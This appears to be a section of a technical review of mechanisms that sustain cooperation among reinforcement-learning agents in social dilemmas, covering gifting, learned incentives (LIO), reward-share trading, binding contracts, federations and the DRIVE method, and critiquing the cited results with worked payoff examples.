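*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) studies a population in which players act on their preferences, but their actual payoffs determine which preferences spread. When players can see one another's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give a higher payoff if everyone played it. In an inefficient population, newcomers that recognise one another can cooperate among themselves and treat everyone else as before, so they get higher payoffs and spread. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the actual payoffs, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

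A fixed sharing weight is much more limited than the preferences in this model, which can take any form. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, an agent at α = 0.5 cooperates with everyone, so seeing its partner's weight would not change what it does. Making weights visible protects sharing in that game only if an owner makes its weight depend on the other's, for example by choosing 0.5 if the other owner does and 0 otherwise.

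An owner can deter cheating without detecting every change. Suppose one owner secretly switches to 0, and the other notices with probability d before play begins and switches too. The first owner then gets 5 − 4d on average, compared with 3 for keeping its promise, so it gains by cheating only if d is below 0.5. A designer can test this by letting owners, or a program that stands in for them, choose weights repeatedly, first with the weights visible and then with them hidden.

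### Gifts

With gifting, an agent decides at each step what to do in the game and whether to give away some of its reward. Lupu and Precup (2020) proposed gifting in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) write in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* that it can improve cooperation during certain phases of training.

In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, the gift comes out of the giver's reward and the other agents split it equally. Giving therefore never benefits the giver in a single-round game. To show the effect over time, they started one Stag Hunt run with agents that gave often. The gifts died out, and the agents ended up hunting together.

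Cooperation could continue after the gifts stop because joint hunting is an equilibrium even without them. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, however, mutual defection would then be the only equilibrium, so cooperation would end.

Wang and colleagues say the benefit comes from reducing the partner's risk, but this explanation is incomplete. If hunting alone yields −6, a gift of 10 leaves the lone hunter with 4. A forager given the same gift would have 11, so foraging is still better by 7. The benefit must come from how gifts affect learning. This may be why joint hunting was about equally common at all three penalties when agents could give.

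Wang and colleagues also tested a ten-round Stag Hunt in which each agent saw its partner's last action. Gifting raised the proportion of runs that ended with both agents hunting stag from 0% to 19.7%. Gifting could last in such a game because an agent can base its next move on whether it received a gift. They note this possibility but leave it for later work.

### Incentives that agents learn to give

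An ordinary learning algorithm is poorly suited to gift actions, as Yang and colleagues explain. The giver pays immediately, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after it has learned from the gift, often several episodes later. Their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent a second network that observes the other agents' actions and sets a reward for each of them, up to a fixed maximum. Training repeats three steps:

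1. The agents play, and each updates its policy using its base reward plus the incentives it received.
2. They play again with the updated policies.
3. Each giver adjusts its incentive network to increase its own base reward in the second round of play, minus c times the incentives it gave in the first.

The incentives are not taken from the giver's reward, so c alone determines how much reward the giver loses by giving. Yang and colleagues set it to 0 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 in Escape Room and 0.0001 in Cleanup. In Cleanup, giving an incentive of 2 therefore reduced the giver's reward by 0.0002, while collecting an apple added 1. Incentives that last under those conditions don't show that an owner would keep giving up reward for them. But a high c can drive the incentives to zero before recipients have had time to respond.

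The Prisoner's Dilemma used to test LIO has payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. Whatever an agent does, its partner's cooperation raises the agent's payoff by 2 and lowers the partner's own payoff by 1. With c = 0, each update raises the incentive for cooperating and lowers the incentive for defecting. Once the incentive for cooperating is larger by more than 1, the partner gains by cooperating. Two LIO agents came close to the maximum total of −2.

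A LIO agent paired with an ordinary selfish learner rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself. The partner did cooperate, but the base rewards were close to 0 for the LIO agent and −3 for the partner, which would have received −2 under mutual defection. If the LIO agent had transferred 1.5 of its own reward to the partner, each would have ended with about −1.5, which is better for both than mutual defection.

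Escape Room provides the best evidence that incentives can last when givers must give up some of their own reward. In groups of two and three, LIO agents came close to the best possible total reward in 20 runs. The agents that left through the door kept rewarding those that pulled the lever, while the lever-pullers learned to give almost nothing. Agents kept giving rewards only where doing so still benefited them. The agents also kept acting at random at least 10% of the time in pairs and 30% in groups of three. Yang and colleagues suggest that this helps keep incentives accurate, because the giver still sometimes sees its partner fail to cooperate.

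In two-agent Cleanup, one agent cleaned the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Yang and colleagues regularly tested the apple collector with scripted partners. At 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, it gave much more to a partner that removed waste than to one that fired its cleaning beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded the misses. The partner it trained with had learned to clean reliably by then, so the apple collector may have forgotten the difference. The training curves don't show this change, but a new partner could exploit it by firing the beam without removing any waste.

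### Trading shares of reward

In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) let agents exchange parts of their future reward, much as investors exchange shares in companies. Both agents start with all of their own reward, and a trade takes place only if both agents choose it. They always exchange equal proportions with no fee, so an agent loses only the reward it hands over, which its share of the other's reward may or may not make up for.

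The table compares five rules in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. Mutual cooperation gives a total of −2 per round, and mutual defection gives −4.

| Rule | Total reward at the end of training |
|---|---|
| No sharing | −4 |
| The designer imposes an equal split | −2 |
| In each round, both rewards are split if both agents choose to share | −4 |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 50% | −2, after a slow start and a drift towards defection |
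| Agents trade shares in blocks of 10% | −2 |

The option to share failed because an agent could refuse to share and defect in the same round. Under the trading rules, holdings carry over between rounds, and an agent can buy back its own shares only if its partner agrees. An agent that has traded away half of its reward therefore can't recover it just before defecting. This difference probably explains why trading worked, although the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

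With blocks of 10%, agents that held about 60% of each other's reward seemed to keep cooperating. They held more than they needed, because cooperation is dominant with these payoffs once α exceeds one third. The holdings that agents settle on therefore do not measure the minimum sharing needed for cooperation.

Kölle and colleagues used a different rule in two-agent Cleanup. Before each episode, each agent chose what fraction of its own reward it wanted to keep, and the higher fraction applied to both. Either agent could therefore prevent sharing by choosing to keep everything, but neither could withdraw partway through the episode. One agent learned to clean while the other collected apples, and their combined reward reached about 11. Kölle and colleagues say it is unclear whether this level is stable.

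### Binding contracts

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, had agents commit to sharing through explicit contracts. One agent proposes a contract that specifies transfers of reward for particular behaviour, the others accept or refuse, and the environment enforces the contract if they accept. Each transfer reduces the giver's reward by the full amount. They proved that if the agents can observe everything and have a wide enough choice of contracts, behaviour is socially optimal in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium where each agent's strategy remains a best reply at every stage of the game. They also trained agents with contracts in the Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public-goods game and more complex games about shared resources.

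Agents can't reduce their sharing while a contract is in force, so whether sharing lasts depends on whether they sign the next one. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, each agent gets 3 under a contract that transfers half of each agent's reward to the other, compared with 1 if they refuse it. Each therefore has a reason to sign every time, as long as the contract lasts until the final round and transfers enough to make cooperation dominant.

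In larger groups, the answer depends on what happens when one agent refuses to sign. In the public-goods game where five agents have 1 unit each and the fund doubles what they put in, each agent gains 1 if all five sign a contract to contribute everything. If the contract takes effect only when all five sign, an agent that refuses gains 0. But if it still binds the other four, the agent that refuses gains 1.6.

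Partial membership can then be stable. Suppose the contract takes effect only if at least three agents sign, and exactly three do. Each signer gains 0.2 and would get 0 if it left, because the contract would lapse. Each outsider gains 1.2 and would get only 0.6 if it joined. No agent gains by switching, so the group gains 3 instead of the 5 it would gain if all five signed. Free-riding may therefore persist even after membership stops falling.

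### Groups that members can leave

*Beyond Mandatory Federations*, by Dong, Li and colleagues, tested voluntary groups of learning agents, called federations, and found that outsiders did worse. Members share the parameters of their policies (the numbers that define each agent's network), not their rewards. The federation combines these parameters into a common policy that steers further training towards a high average reward, evenly divided.

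In three games about limited resources, half of the agents joined, and those that stayed out earned less on average than the members. A version with compulsory membership had the highest collective return. In one of the games, Dong and colleagues also tried several smaller federations and found that two fixed, separate groups did better than groups that changed and overlapped. They suggest that overlapping groups find it harder to reach consensus.

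These results don't show that members would choose to stay, because membership was fixed when training began. Dong and colleagues leave free entry and exit during training to future work. Comparing members with outsiders also doesn't show what a member would earn by leaving. In the public-goods example, the three signers stay in the contract because leaving wouldn't increase their earnings, even though the outsiders earn six times as much as they do.

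### When the size of the rewards changes

Sharing can also stop working when payoffs change, even if no agent decides to end it. In a method called MATE, agents reward cooperation by exchanging a fixed token worth x. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, x must be at least 1 for sharing to work. If all the payoffs become five times as large, the agents face the same dilemma, but x must be at least 5.

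In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by rescaling all the agents' rewards in the same way during training. In separate runs, the rewards rose steadily, decayed towards zero, jumped in steps, or oscillated. The games were a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. The researchers ran each method 20 times. LIO maintained its level of cooperation only in four-agent Coins, and MATE did so only in Harvest when the rewards rose steadily.

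Their own method, DRIVE, ties the incentive to differences between rewards. An agent whose last step went at least as well as expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its recent average reward and sends back the difference. The reporting agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own. If an agent in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game repeatedly defects against a cooperator, it reports 5 and gets a reply of −5, so it trains on 0 and its partner trains on 5. Cooperation is then dominant at any scale of reward.

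DRIVE maintained cooperation under all four kinds of change, except for short dips when the oscillating rewards came close to zero. An ordinary linear mix should be just as robust to a common change of scale, because its thresholds are ratios of payoff differences, but Altmann and colleagues did not include one. Changing only some agents' rewards would also have been a useful test, because a fixed α could then become too low for the agents whose rewards had grown.

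DRIVE depends on agents reporting honestly. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation, and that if every agent stops taking part, the group returns to ordinary selfish learning. They expect that an agent that merely stops sending reports will gain no lasting advantage, because it also loses the benefits of the exchange. But by their formula, a lone defector that neither sends nor receives a report keeps its full payoff of 5, while cooperating would give it 3. An agent's owner could therefore profit by switching off the reports.

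### Partners that are still learning

Cooperation can also break down because agents keep experimenting. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) argues that a learning agent can't distinguish a partner's random exploration from a real change of strategy. In a Stag Hunt, a few unlucky rounds can push an agent's belief that its partner will cooperate below the critical level, and the agent then learns to forage.

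This effect can be large. Wang and colleagues' agents began by choosing at random 30% of the time. Without gifts, they had only two actions, so even a partner committed to hunting would have hunted in 85% of rounds. That is above a selfish agent's critical belief when the reward for hunting alone is −2, but below it when the reward is −6 or −10. Early in training, an agent facing either of the two larger penalties therefore did better by foraging, however committed its partner was. This helps explain why joint hunting was so much rarer at those penalties.

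Sharing provides a wide margin here, because the critical belief at α = 0.5 is at most 0.46 for all of these penalties. A designer who wants to phase out sharing in a Stag Hunt should therefore wait until the agents explore less. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 Prisoner's Dilemma, phasing out sharing is never safe, because defection is dominant for selfish agents.

Ganguly and colleagues propose making smaller updates to an agent's tendency to hunt when its partner is unpredictable. The evidence for this method is weak. They report that it lowers the critical belief in one Stag Hunt from 0.70 to 0.58, but their formula gives 0.68. They also describe the same setting as risk-averse in one place and risk-seeking in another. In their main experiment, the partner drew its strategy at random and never learned, so the results don't show whether the method would preserve cooperation between two learning agents.

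### Signs of decay in a long run

Collective return often changes last, so a designer also needs to record the weights or transfers, which agents take part, and each agent's base reward. The table lists signs to look for during a long run.

| Sign | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers shrink while cooperation continues | The agents no longer need to share, or cooperation is about to fail | Copy the group, turn off sharing in the copy and continue training it |
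| Transfers stay the same size while base rewards grow | The incentive has become too small | Plot transfers as a fraction of base reward |
| Agents reward useless actions | The incentives have lost their accuracy | Test agents with scripted partners at regular intervals |
| Agents refuse more trades, reports or contracts | Leaving has become profitable | Compare an agent's base reward before and after it leaves |
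| Returns rise and fall in long waves | Agents repeatedly abandon sharing and return to it | Plot sharing weights and returns together over several waves |
| Cooperation falls towards the critical belief | Exploration or bad luck could tip the group into defection | Reduce exploration in a copy and see whether cooperation recovers |

A short run can miss these signs or mislead. The agents that traded in blocks of 50% drifted towards defection before they learned to cooperate, and one group of D3C agents in Coins learned to cooperate, stopped, and then started again. Training should therefore continue well after returns level off.

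The designer can also disturb a stable group by setting one agent's sharing weight to 0 for a while, then restoring it. If the others stop sharing and don't resume once it is restored, a temporary change by one owner would be enough to end the scheme.
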